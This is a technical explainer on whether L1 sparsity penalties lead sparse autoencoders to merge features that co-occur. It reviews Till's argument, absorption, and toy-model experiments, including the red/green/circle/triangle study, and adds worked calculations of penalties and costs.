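# Do sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders merge features that occur together?

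## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for it to merge features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept a person can name. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). It has spread quickly, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies from language processing alone. In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the sparsity penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps the sum short, also favours giving one direction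 to two concepts that often occur together.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the list had 512 entries, one per neuron. Individual neurons were hard to interpret. For example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

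The alternative is to look for directions. A feature is a concept that researchers assume the network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when every feature has such a direction and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Suppose the feature "this token is 'the'" has direction t and "this is mathematical prose" has direction m. The word "the" in the middle of a proof then gives an activation of roughly t + m, plus the contributions of any other active features.

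A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may hold many more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. In one of their demonstrations, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Once the features became rare, it began to fit in extra ones.

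All of this is a hypothesis, and its strong form, that all features are linear directions, is probably false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the weaker claim that some features are, and lists counterexamples to the strong form, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such circles can also arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, so the counterexamples may be weaker than they seem. The question of merging doesn't require the strong form, only two features that each have their own direction and are sometimes active on the same token.

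### The autoencoder and its loss

Write x for the activation. The autoencoder computes a code z, and from the code a reconstruction x̂:

```
z    = ReLU(W_e x + b)
x̂    = W_d z + b_d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ · (sum of the entries of z)
```

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent's activation is zero unless x matches its encoder direction (a row of W_e) strongly enough to exceed a threshold set by b. An active latent adds its decoder direction (a column of W_d), multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction. The term b_d is a constant offset. Bricken and colleagues also subtract it from x before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b. They trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors.

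The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a coefficient λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, and the average of this number over inputs is called L0. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, because a count changes in whole steps and has no useful slope. Training therefore penalises the sum of the activations instead.

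The penalty can shrink without any gain in sparsity. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but halves the penalty. Repeating this rescaling brings the penalty close to zero. The standard remedy is to hold each decoder column at length one throughout training. A latent's activation then equals the length of the vector it contributes to the reconstruction, and λ is the penalty per unit of that length.

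Even with the loophole closed, penalizing the sum of the activations makes them too small, which penalizing the count would not do. Suppose one latent points exactly along a feature present at strength 1. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 1/2, with a loss of 0.75, while the correct activation of 1 gives a loss of 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this case to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activations under an L1 penalty.

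*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the effect directly by freezing which latents fired on each input and refitting only their strengths. In an L1 autoencoder, refitting raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents active per input and has no L1 penalty, the average strength did not change.

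Shrinkage alone doesn't mean that features have merged, because the latent in the example still points in the right direction and only its activation is too small. Merging would be an error in the direction itself. The two problems may well have a common cause, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the shrunken activations back up does not repair all of the damage, and they take this as evidence that the L1 penalty also distorts the directions an autoencoder learns.

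### What counts as a true feature

Saying that an autoencoder has merged two features assumes that they were distinct to begin with. Till takes the phrase "true feature" from Bricken and colleagues and gives it a rough definition with three conditions. A true feature is a linear direction that encodes one reasonably clear quantity. It plays a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the network's output in an understandable way. It is also atomic, meaning that an arbitrary combination of two true features is not itself a true feature. Till says that no definition is universally accepted.

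The direction t + m could meet the first two conditions, because it is linear and turning it up would presumably make the model more likely to continue with a mathematical noun. Only the third condition, atomicity, rules it out. A reader who rejects atomicity has no reason to object to a latent for "'the' in mathematical prose", which is an intelligible meaning.

Researchers have not settled what a feature is, or whether there is a single true set of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, linear directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited width would return an idealised set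 of true features. They pictured that set as tight clusters of very specific features, and would not have been surprised to find a separate one for each mathematical use of "the". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues doubt that autoencoders of any width find a unique and complete list of atomic features, and are unsure whether such a list exists.

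Many papers use "feature" both for what the network represents and for the autoencoder's units. In this report, "feature" means only what the network represents, and the autoencoder's units are called "latents."

### Four outcomes for one pair of features

Two features co-occur when both are active on the same input, as "the" and "mathematical prose" are at every "the" in a proof. They are correlated if they co-occur more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose 5% of tokens are "the" and 2% of tokens are in mathematical prose. If the two features were independent, both would be active on 0.1% of tokens, so they are correlated only if the actual rate is higher. Unrelated features therefore often co-occur, and an argument that relies only on co-occurrence applies to many more pairs of features than one that relies on correlation.

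Nesting is stricter still. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call two features parent and child if the parent fires whenever the child does. In their example, the feature for the word "short" never fires without the feature "starts with S". "The" and "mathematical prose" are not nested, because "the" also appears in newspapers and proofs contain many words other than "the".

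The table shows what an autoencoder might do with the pair. Its cells give the decoder directions of the latents that fire.

| Outcome | "the" in a news story | "the" in a proof | another word in a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean latents | t | t and m, from two latents | m |
| Composite latent | t | t + m, from one latent | m |
| Absorption | t | t + m, from one latent | (m never occurs without t) |
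| Splitting, in a wider autoencoder | a latent for "the" in news | a latent for "the" in mathematics | no change |

A composite latent is one whose decoder direction is a sum of two or more features. Other papers call this feature composition; *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle". In the version Till describes, the clean latents remain alongside the composite one, but their encoders acquire negative weights that stop them from firing when both features are present. Without those weights, all three latents would fire on "the" in a proof, making the code less sparse than it would be without the composite latent. This arrangement also uses three latents to represent two features.

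Absorption needs a nested pair, so suppose instead that the feature "mathematical prose" (the child) fires only on the word "the" (the parent). The child's latent now includes the parent's direction and adds t + m, and the latent for "the" doesn't fire in proofs. The child's latent is composite by the definition above, but this case needs only two latents because m never has to be reconstructed alone. Absorption is also easy to miss, because someone who inspects the latent for "the" will find that it fires only on "the" and may not notice that it fails to fire on "the" in proofs. In partial absorption it still fires there, but weakly.

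Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow autoencoder is replaced by several more specific latents in a wider one. For example, a general latent for "the" may split into one for "the" in news, one for "the" in mathematics and so on. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts in one of their dictionaries. Splitting alone does not show whether features have merged. If the network stores t and m separately, the new latents are composites. If it has a distinct direction for each sort of "the", each new latent matches one direction, and the narrow autoencoder's general latent covered several. Chanin and colleagues consider ordinary splitting fairly benign. For example, a latent for words that start with L may divide into one for capitals and one for small letters, both still easy to recognise.

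### Toy models and cosine scores

In a language model, nobody knows t or m in advance. Researchers therefore have to defend an interpretation of each latent, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, whereas on synthetic data they can compare the autoencoder with the dictionary that generated the data.

Researchers therefore use toy models. The experimenter picks a set of directions, decides how often each feature fires and which features fire together, adds up the directions of the features that fire, and trains an autoencoder only on the sums. Many such experiments have fewer than ten features. The largest standard one, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions and has separate controls for correlation and nesting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails when every feature is linear by construction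 is unlikely to work on a real model. But merging in a toy model shows only that features can merge at the firing rates the experimenter chose. We would still need to find out whether real features fire at those rates.

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product. Experimenters apply it to decoder directions because encoder directions serve a different purpose and tilt away from neighbouring features to avoid activating on them by mistake. A replication published with *Towards Monosemanticity* found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

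When an autoencoder hasn't merged features, each decoder column lines up with one feature and no other. Chanin and colleagues found this in a control experiment, where they gave an autoencoder with four latents four independent, perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. A decoder column that blends two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each. An unequal blend is harder to spot. With two parts of one feature to one part of the other, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.45, and a hasty reader could mistake the latent for a slightly noisy version of the first feature.

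For large dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features one to one to maximize the total cosine, and report the pairs' average cosine. This average can hide merging. For example, if there are three perpendicular features and an autoencoder's three latents point along the first, the second and the sum of those two, the best pairing has cosines of 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. The average would be the same if the third latent were dead and pointed in no useful direction, so distinguishing the two cases requires the full grid of cosines between latents and features.

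Even the grid may not show absorption, at least on the parent's side, because the parent's latent keeps its correct decoder direction and is wrong only about when it fires. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a second score that can detect this, the F1 between a latent's firing and that of its best-matched feature, which falls with both false alarms and misses. If a fifth of all occurrences of "the" were in proofs and the latent for "the" missed exactly those, its cosine with t would still be 1, but its F1 would be 0.89.

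## Why would an L1 penalty reward merging features that fire together?

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till imagines a layer with three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is much rarer. The autoencoder could give each feature its own latent, but Till argues that training may instead produce one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

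This arrangement is sparser because the composite latent activates alone when features 1 and 2 occur together, whereas one latent per feature would require two activations. However, the autoencoder cannot reconstruct feature 3. If feature 3 is rare enough and λ is high enough, the gain in sparsity outweighs the loss in reconstruction. Till considers this harmful because anyone studying the autoencoder would learn nothing about feature 3 and would also find a latent with a sensible meaning and no sign that it combines two features.

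Till gives no figures. The calculations below are additions to his argument and use the loss described earlier, with decoder columns of length one.

### What a composite latent saves

Suppose the features have perpendicular directions f1, f2 and f3 of length one, and each feature fires at strength 1. When features 1 and 2 co-occur, the activation is f1 + f2. Two separate latents reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The composite latent's column must also have length one, so it is (f1 + f2)/√2, and the latent needs an activation of √2 to produce the same sum, for a penalty of about 1.414λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the composite lowers the loss by about 0.586λ at every co-occurrence.

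Geometrically, the two separate latents follow two sides of a square, and the composite follows the diagonal. The L1 penalty is proportional to the length of the path, so using the composite reduces the penalty by only 29%, even though it halves the number of active latents.

Trained autoencoders learn this shortcut in at least one setting. In October 2024, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* reported an experiment with four perpendicular features, one of which fired only when another did. When both of those features were active at strength 1, a single latent fired, with an activation of 1.42.

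Merging two features reduces the penalty less when they already point in similar directions. If their cosine similarity is c, the composite reduces the penalty by (2 − √(2 + 2c))λ, which is 0.39λ at a cosine of 0.3 and 0.27λ at 0.5. The reduction is larger for bigger groups. For example, merging three perpendicular features lowers the penalty from 3λ to 1.73λ.

The saving also depends on how strongly each feature fires. Suppose feature 1 fires at strength a and feature 2 at strength b. The composite can cover both features up to the smaller of the two strengths, and the stronger feature's own latent can add the remainder. The saving is then 0.586λ × min(a, b), which is small if either feature fires weakly.

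Nothing in this arithmetic requires the features to be correlated. Every co-occurrence brings the saving, including those that happen by chance.

The saving also doesn't come from the rule that decoder columns have length one. Some autoencoders drop that rule and penalise each activation multiplied by the length of its column. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two versions have the same best solutions up to a rescaling.

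### What dropping a rare feature costs

With only three latents, the composite needs a latent that would otherwise represent feature 3. Without that latent, feature 3 adds 1 to the squared error each time it fires. With it, feature 3 would have added a penalty of λ. Dropping the feature therefore costs 1 − λ per occurrence. If features 1 and 2 co-occur on a share p12 of inputs and feature 3 fires on a share p3, merging lowers the loss when

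```
p3 · (1 − λ)  <  0.586 λ · p12
```

At λ = 0.1, feature 3 must be about 15 times rarer than the pair. This ignores shrinkage, which changes the result only slightly unless λ is large.

| λ | Pair must be more common than feature 3 by a factor of | The same, with shrinkage | If the pair is on 0.1% of tokens, feature 3 must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1 token in 1,700 |
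| 0.1 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 1 token in 15,400 |
| 0.01 | 169 | 170 | 1 token in 169,000 |

A feature that fires on one token in 169,000 is rare, but it would still appear about 47,000 times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues trained on.

These values of λ are for features that fire at strength 1, so they are not comparable with the coefficients reported in papers. Weaker features are much easier to displace than those in the table, because the error from dropping a feature grows with the square of its strength. If feature 3 fires at strength 0.5, dropping it at λ = 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.20 per occurrence, and it need be only about 3.4 times rarer than the pair to be displaced.

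If feature 2 seldom appears without feature 1, training could instead drop the latent for feature 2 alone and keep the one for feature 3. When feature 2 appears alone, it would then activate the composite latent at about 0.71, which reconstructs half of feature 2 and wrongly adds an equal amount of feature 1, giving a squared error of 1/2. At λ = 0.1, this lowers the total loss when feature 2 appears with feature 1 at least about eight times as often as without it.

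*Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* includes a run with this result. One feature fired alongside another in 95% of its occurrences. With an L1 coefficient of 0.02, the composite latent fired at 1.40 for the pair and at 0.70 for the first feature alone. With a coefficient of 0.005, two latents still fired on the pair, at 1.07 and 0.61. In this case the stronger penalty merged the features more fully, as expected from the arithmetic.

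### The encoder that merging requires

The calculations so far let the latents take whatever activations give the lowest penalty. A real encoder has less freedom, because it computes each activation from one weighted sum of the input, a bias and a ReLU. A commenter on Till's post pointed out that feature 1 points partly along f1 + f2, so the composite latent will fire when feature 1 appears alone unless a negative bias prevents it. The latents for the single features must also stay off when the pair appears. Till replied that the encoder needs thresholds as well as the negative weights described earlier.

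Another commenter supplied a coded example. Adjusted for decoder columns of length one, it reads as follows, where x1 and x2 are the strengths of features 1 and 2 in the activation:

```
z1   = ReLU(x1 − x2)
z2   = ReLU(x2 − x1)
z12  = √2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
```

When the two features fire at equal strength, the first two latents cancel to zero, and the composite fires only if the strengths add up to more than 1. This works perfectly for the inputs in the commenter's example, where every feature is either off or at strength 1, but it goes wrong when strengths vary.

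| Input | z1 | z2 | z12 | Reconstructed strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone, at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 (correct) |
| Both, at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 and 1 (correct) |
| Both, at 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Feature 1 alone, at 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.5 and 0.25 |
| Feature 1 alone, at 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 3 and 1 |

The problem is the composite latent, which should output √2 × min(a, b) but receives a weighted sum that doesn't determine min(a, b). The two single latents output exactly the remainder of the stronger feature, whatever the strengths.

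Small variations in firing strength can cancel the whole saving. Suppose the two features always fire with equal strength t, which varies around 1. With these weights, the squared error on a pair is 2(t − 1)². At λ = 0.1, this error cancels the saving once the standard deviation of t reaches about 0.17, even before counting errors when only one feature fires.

Training might find better weights, but none would remove the difficulty. A ReLU unit's output at the midpoint between two inputs is never higher than the average of its outputs at those inputs. An input with both features at strength 1 is the midpoint between feature 1 alone at strength 2 and feature 2 alone at strength 2. A composite latent that stays off for each feature alone at strength 2 must therefore stay off for the pair at strength 1. Till's solution works cleanly only if lone features never get twice as strong as paired ones.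 Even then, it is exact only when strengths are nearly fixed.

Nested pairs largely avoid this problem, because the composite latent only has to track the child. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* varied the parent's strength with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the features still merged. The composite latent fired steadily at 1.37, and the parent's own latent made up the difference, activating at 0.20 when the parent was at full strength and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

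In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) study sparse codes with at least two entries active at a time, compressed into fewer dimensions than the code has entries. They prove that a one-layer encoder cannot recover all such codes, even where recovery is possible in principle. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's best code and the best code available. Their example has three sources in two dimensions, the same as here once a composite latent joins f1 and f2 in a single plane. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise treats the standard encoder as a fast approximation that can miss better sparse codes.

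This limit makes merging less favourable in Till's example. Dorrell notes that a one-layer encoder can produce the optimal code when all decoder columns are perpendicular. The composite column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each column it combines, so the optimal code generally requires the latents to inhibit one another directly, through connections that a standard autoencoder lacks. The three clean latents can therefore achieve their ideal loss, while the merged ones usually fall short of theirs. The clean solution's advantage is smaller in a real network, because features in superposition are not perpendicular and it has an amortisation gap too.

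A better encoder could thus increase the incentive to merge. One extra layer can compute the missing quantity, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and the composite could then reduce the L1 penalty by the full amount however strongly each feature fires. O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with an additional layer, given enough computation, predicted the true codes better than the standard encoder on synthetic data with 16 sources in 8 dimensions. But they measured how well encoders infer known codes, so the result does not show whether such an encoder would merge features when it also has to learn the dictionary.

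### A lower λ, or more latents

One way out that Till considers is to lower λ until feature 3 is worth representing. He warns that this may bring feature 3 back but sacrifice the sparsity that made the autoencoder useful, because a low penalty also does little to discourage representing one feature with an arbitrary mixture of latents. Any λ would then be a compromise, and he doubts that a good one exists, because Bricken and colleagues tried several values and found feature splitting at all of them.

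The arithmetic supports part of this reply. The saving is proportional to λ, so it never reaches zero, and there is always some feature rare enough to lose its latent. But the required rarity rises quickly as λ falls, from 15-fold at λ = 0.1 to 169-fold at λ = 0.01. The encoder's errors on varying strengths also do not shrink with the saving, and at λ = 0.01 a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the shared strength is enough to cancel the saving. A low λ could therefore prevent most mergers of this type. The evidence from feature splitting counts against a good λ only if the split latents are composites, which is Till's interpretation and not an established fact.

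The other possible solution is a wider autoencoder. With four latents, the composite no longer has to displace feature 3. Till accepts this if features 1 and 2 always fire in the same proportion. He argues that if the proportion varies, the fourth latent may represent a second composite with a different mix, and that a real network has a great many groups of features that co-occur in varying proportions. Even if an autoencoder were wide enough for all the common composites and all the rare features, the features would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings.

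To see when a second composite would displace feature 3, suppose feature 1 fires at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5. The L1 penalty is 1.5λ with separate latents, 1.207λ with the existing composite plus a remainder, and 1.118λ with a new composite that has exactly the right mix. The new latent saves a further 0.089λ, so at λ = 0.1 it displaces feature 3 only if feature 3 is about 100 times rarer than inputs of this type. If the encoder cannot use the existing composite on these inputs, the new latent replaces two separate ones and saves 0.382λ, so feature 3 need only be about 24 times rarer. Till's reply holds in both cases, but each additional composite saves less.

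Extra width also favours his conclusion by removing the competition for latents. The rare feature prevented composites only while it competed with them for the same latent. Once every feature has a latent, a spare one can become a composite without displacing any feature, so any resulting reduction in the L1 penalty lowers the loss.

Chanin and colleagues tested both remedies on absorption in language models. They compared many autoencoders of different widths and sparsities on identifying the first letter of a word, a task where they knew the right answer, and concluded that adjusting width or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. That agrees with Till's pessimism, though absorption involves nested features, which are the easiest to merge.

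### Unlimited width

A commenter on Till's post extended the argument about width to an autoencoder with unlimited latents and unlimited data. It could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for every combination of features. That would be as sparse as possible but useless, because it would discard all the structure in the data. The commenter concluded that reconstruction and sparsity are not what researchers ultimately want, and only happen to work reasonably well at practical sizes. The extreme case would need exponentially many latents. For smaller autoencoders, the commenter thought too much splitting was better than too little, because researchers can still trace a computation through features that have been split.

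Till agreed with most of this but doubted that an autoencoder with one hidden layer could reach the limit. Unless all inputs had the same length, a latent tuned to one direction would also fire on strong inputs in neighbouring directions, so several latents would fire at once. The composite latent in the three-feature example has the same problem.

Dorrell has since worked out that, for the L1 objective alone, one latent per data point is an optimal solution if there are enough latents and the encoder is free to choose the best activations. As with the diagonal of the square, if two latents with different directions fire on a data point, a third that points straight at it can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. Fewer latents suffice when data points lie on the same ray from the decoder's constant offset, because one latent can reconstruct them all by firing at different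 strengths. Points within λ/2 of the offset need no latent.

This is why fixed proportions matter in Till's example. If two features always fire together at equal strength, their combined activations lie on a single ray, however much that strength varies, and one composite latent covers it. If the ratio varies, the activations lie on many rays, and the objective rewards a latent for each. Even with unlimited width, the L1 objective would therefore never recover the underlying features if they co-occur. Till's doubt still applies to a standard autoencoder, because Dorrell's general result assumes an encoder that can always find the best code.

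### Stability of the unmerged solution

Training may not find a merged solution even if it has a lower loss. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can stop at an unmerged solution if every small change from there raises the loss. Turning feature 3's latent into a composite is a large change, and the intermediate versions may have a higher loss than either the original or the composite.

Dorrell derives conditions under which no small mixing of other latents' activity into the code lowers the loss to first order. The conditions hold if, while any one feature is off, the others still reach the extremes of their range. The features in Till's example meet this condition if each also fires alone and all can co-occur. At a small λ, three clean latents should then be stable in this sense even when the merged arrangement has a lower loss. Nested features fail the condition because the child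 never fires while the parent is off. Dorrell also trained two-latent dictionaries on pairs of features and found substantial mixing only where the conditions predicted it.

According to Dorrell, even stable latents mix correlated features slightly in their decoder columns at any λ above zero. For a positively correlated pair, each column tilts a little towards the other feature, which lets both latents fire less when the two features appear together. This milder form of merging depends on the features' covariance and disappears if they are independent, whereas a separate composite latent can reduce the L1 penalty even when features co-occur only by chance.

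## Did the first toy model with paired features show merging, or was its ground truth badly chosen?

In March 2024, the month after Till's post, Anders, Neo and colleagues tested his argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They built a toy model with four features that occurred in pairs, and most of the autoencoders they trained on it learned composite latents. Commenters objected that the composites were the natural way to describe such data, and that the researchers had chosen the wrong directions as the ground truth. This objection holds for the data in which paired features had equal strengths, but it is much weaker where the strengths varied or features often appeared alone.

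### Four features in two dimensions

The design follows an example by the researcher Chris Olah, in which every object has one colour and one shape. The features in the experiment were only entries in a list of four numbers, but we can call them red, green, circle and triangle. Each input contained one colour and one shape, and each of the four possible pairs made up a quarter of the inputs.

No input was both red and green, or both a circle and a triangle. Half of the inputs were red and half were circles. Color and shape were chosen independently, so a quarter of the inputs were red circles. Red and circle often occurred together without being correlated, so the experiment tests whether co-occurrence alone is enough to cause merging.

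Anders and colleagues first trained a small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, to compress the four numbers into two and then recover them. The autoencoder received only the two compressed numbers. The network put red and green in opposite directions along one line, and circle and triangle in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The researchers were surprised that it used superposition, because each feature was active on half of the inputs, which is far from rare. But opposite directions cause little confusion between two features that never occur together.

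We can picture the result as a compass on which red points east, green west, circle north and triangle south. A clean latent points in one of these four directions. A red circle lies somewhere in the north-east quarter, and a composite latent for "red circle" points north-east.

Anders and colleagues varied how strongly the features fired:

- **Equal strengths:** both features in a pair had the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1.
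- **Independent strengths:** each feature in a pair had its own random strength between 0 and 1.
- **Mostly single features:** 75% of inputs contained only one feature, and the rest were pairs with independent strengths. They also tried a version with 50%.

They then trained autoencoders on the two compressed numbers, using an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. They divided the reconstruction error by the squared length of the activation so that strong and weak inputs counted equally. They tried five learning rates, spanning at least a hundredfold range, and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1. For every combination, they trained five autoencoders from different starting points and plotted both the one with the lowest loss and the one whose latents were closest to representing single features.

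### Composites at most settings

With equal strengths, the researchers looked closely at one combination of settings, with λ at 0.3. All five autoencoders had learned composites, and only one had any latent that matched a true feature. Across the whole range of settings, one combination produced a mostly clean autoencoder, but Anders and colleagues suspected that its λ was too low to enforce sparsity.

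They expected independent strengths to produce fewer composites, because the pairs would no longer lie along fixed directions. Instead the composites became cleaner, and almost all of the latents pointed midway between a colour and a shape. A few autoencoders with a high learning rate and a low λ did find the true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composites. This is what we would expect if the loss itself favours the wrong answer, as Till argues.

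When most inputs had only one feature, the results were mixed. At some settings the lowest-loss autoencoder found true features, which had never happened when every input was a pair. At others it still found composites, and neither the learning rate nor λ reliably predicted which it would find. Anders and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty can produce composites even when an autoencoder sees the true features on their own 75% of the time. Their probabilities make this more striking than they mention, because the composites joined features that occurred together less often than independent features would. Red and circle each appeared on 31% of these inputs, so if they were independent they would co-occur on about 9.8%, but they co-occurred on only 6.25%.

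An added penalty on the cosine similarity between latents did not help in this toy model.

### Do the data contain the true directions?

One commenter, Shehper, argued that the autoencoders had not failed. Any plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the experimenters had picked one pair to generate the data. The autoencoder is trained only on the resulting points, which in Shehper's view contain no information about that choice, so nobody should expect it to recover the original pair. The trained autoencoders had found four directions in opposite pairs, as they should, but not the four that the experimenters had used to generate the data.

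This is correct when the strengths are equal. Suppose another experiment has four features pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, and exactly one fires on each input, at a random strength between 0 and 1.41. The resulting points are identical to those from red, green, circle and triangle. No method could use the data to tell the two experiments apart, and the version with one feature per input is the simpler explanation. Anders and colleagues had partly anticipated this, calling the setup contrived and saying that composites were probably a more natural basis for it.

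If the strengths of the two features are independent, the points do favour particular axes. Shehper suggested plotting them to confirm that they don't, but the plot would show an evenly filled square with its sides parallel to the true directions. The two coordinates vary independently only along those directions, where the strength of the colour doesn't help predict the strength of the shape. Along the diagonals, a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be small, because the point would otherwise lie outside the square. A method designed to look for independent coordinates could therefore find the true features in these data, but the L1 penalty does not reward independence.

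In another comment on the post, Lawrence Chan argued instead that the data did have preferred directions, but that these were the diagonals. With equal strengths, every point lies on a diagonal of the square, so one composite latent needs less total activation than two clean ones. He added that people expect an L1 penalty to recover true features because it favours directions that describe the data with little total activation. On this view, the penalty worked properly and the ground truth was badly chosen.

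Chan described the diagonals as the principal components of both paired datasets. That isn't strictly right, because principal components are the directions of greatest variance, and both datasets vary equally in every direction. But his argument about total activation doesn't depend on the diagonals being principal components.

Anders accepted the criticism of the equal-strength data. He wrote that the actual features in those data were not the ones he had intended, so the autoencoder wasn't really learning composites. He wished he had started with independent strengths, where the result had surprised him. After a month of further experiments, he no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

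Anders conceded less to Shehper. In the toy model, someone who knows the composites can add them and halve the result to recover the original features. Anders doubted that this would work in a language model, where a researcher might find latents for "the" in three different contexts and have no way to extract a general feature for "the", if there is one. He did agree with Shehper that the experiment differed from Till's example in an important way. Till had predicted that a rare feature would lose its latent, but in the experiment all four directions were still represented, though rotated. Till replied that he expected features to go missing when some were much rarer than others, and every feature in this experiment was equally common.

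Till also noticed that many of the autoencoders had not minimised their own loss. He reasoned that with equal strengths, the best latents should point exactly along the diagonals for any λ, but very few settings had come close. This was a separate problem from the one in his post, which was about a bad objective. He suspected that having so few parameters made it easy for training to get stuck. Anders was also surprised and could not explain the failure. He called the model an extremely pathological case and said that larger dictionaries got stuck less often in preliminary experiments.

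### What the penalty favours in each dataset

After Till's last point, it is still unclear which composites were optimal under the penalty and which were training failures. To address this, I added a calculation that is not in the post or comments. It compares the L1 penalty for four clean latents with the penalty for four latents on the diagonals. It assumes that the four features have length one and point exactly along the compass directions, that their strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that reconstruction is perfect.

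Both arrangements can reconstruct every input with a one-layer encoder, because one is the other rotated by 45 degrees. Varying strengths therefore don't cause the difficulty here that they caused for a composite latent in Till's three-feature example.

If a red circle has red at strength a and circle at strength b, the clean latents fire at a and b, for a total of a + b. With diagonal latents, the north-east one fires at (a + b)/√2. If red is stronger than circle, that latent alone gives too little red and too much circle, so the south-east latent corrects both by firing at (a − b)/√2. The total is √2 times the larger of the two strengths. When only one feature is present, at strength a, the clean total is a, but two diagonal latents must fire, and their total is √2 a.

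| Data | L1 cost, clean latents | L1 cost, diagonal latents | Active latents, clean and diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 and 1 |
| Pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 and 2 |
| 50% single features, independent strengths | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.5 and 2 |
| 75% single features, independent strengths | 0.625 | 0.77 | 1.25 and 2 |

The L1 penalties are averages per input, before multiplying by λ. With equal strengths, the composites lower the penalty by 29%, as in Till's example. With independent strengths, they lower it by only 6% and don't reduce the number of active latents. The penalty keeps falling as the four latents rotate together from the compass directions to the diagonals, so the true features have the highest penalty of any orientation in this rotation. The L1 penalty therefore favours merged features here, even though the data could have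 revealed the true ones.

The composites were cleaner with independent strengths, even though merging lowers the sparsity penalty about a fifth as much in that case. The size of the incentive cannot explain why, and Till's suspicion about training seems more plausible.

On the mostly single data, by contrast, clean latents incur an 18% smaller penalty than diagonal ones, so the penalty did not favour the composites that Anders and colleagues found there. At the settings where the best of five runs had composites, all five runs had missed a better solution. Shrinkage at their largest λ narrows the gap between the two arrangements but doesn't close it. Their experiment therefore doesn't support their most striking claim, that the penalty leads to composites even when features usually appear alone.

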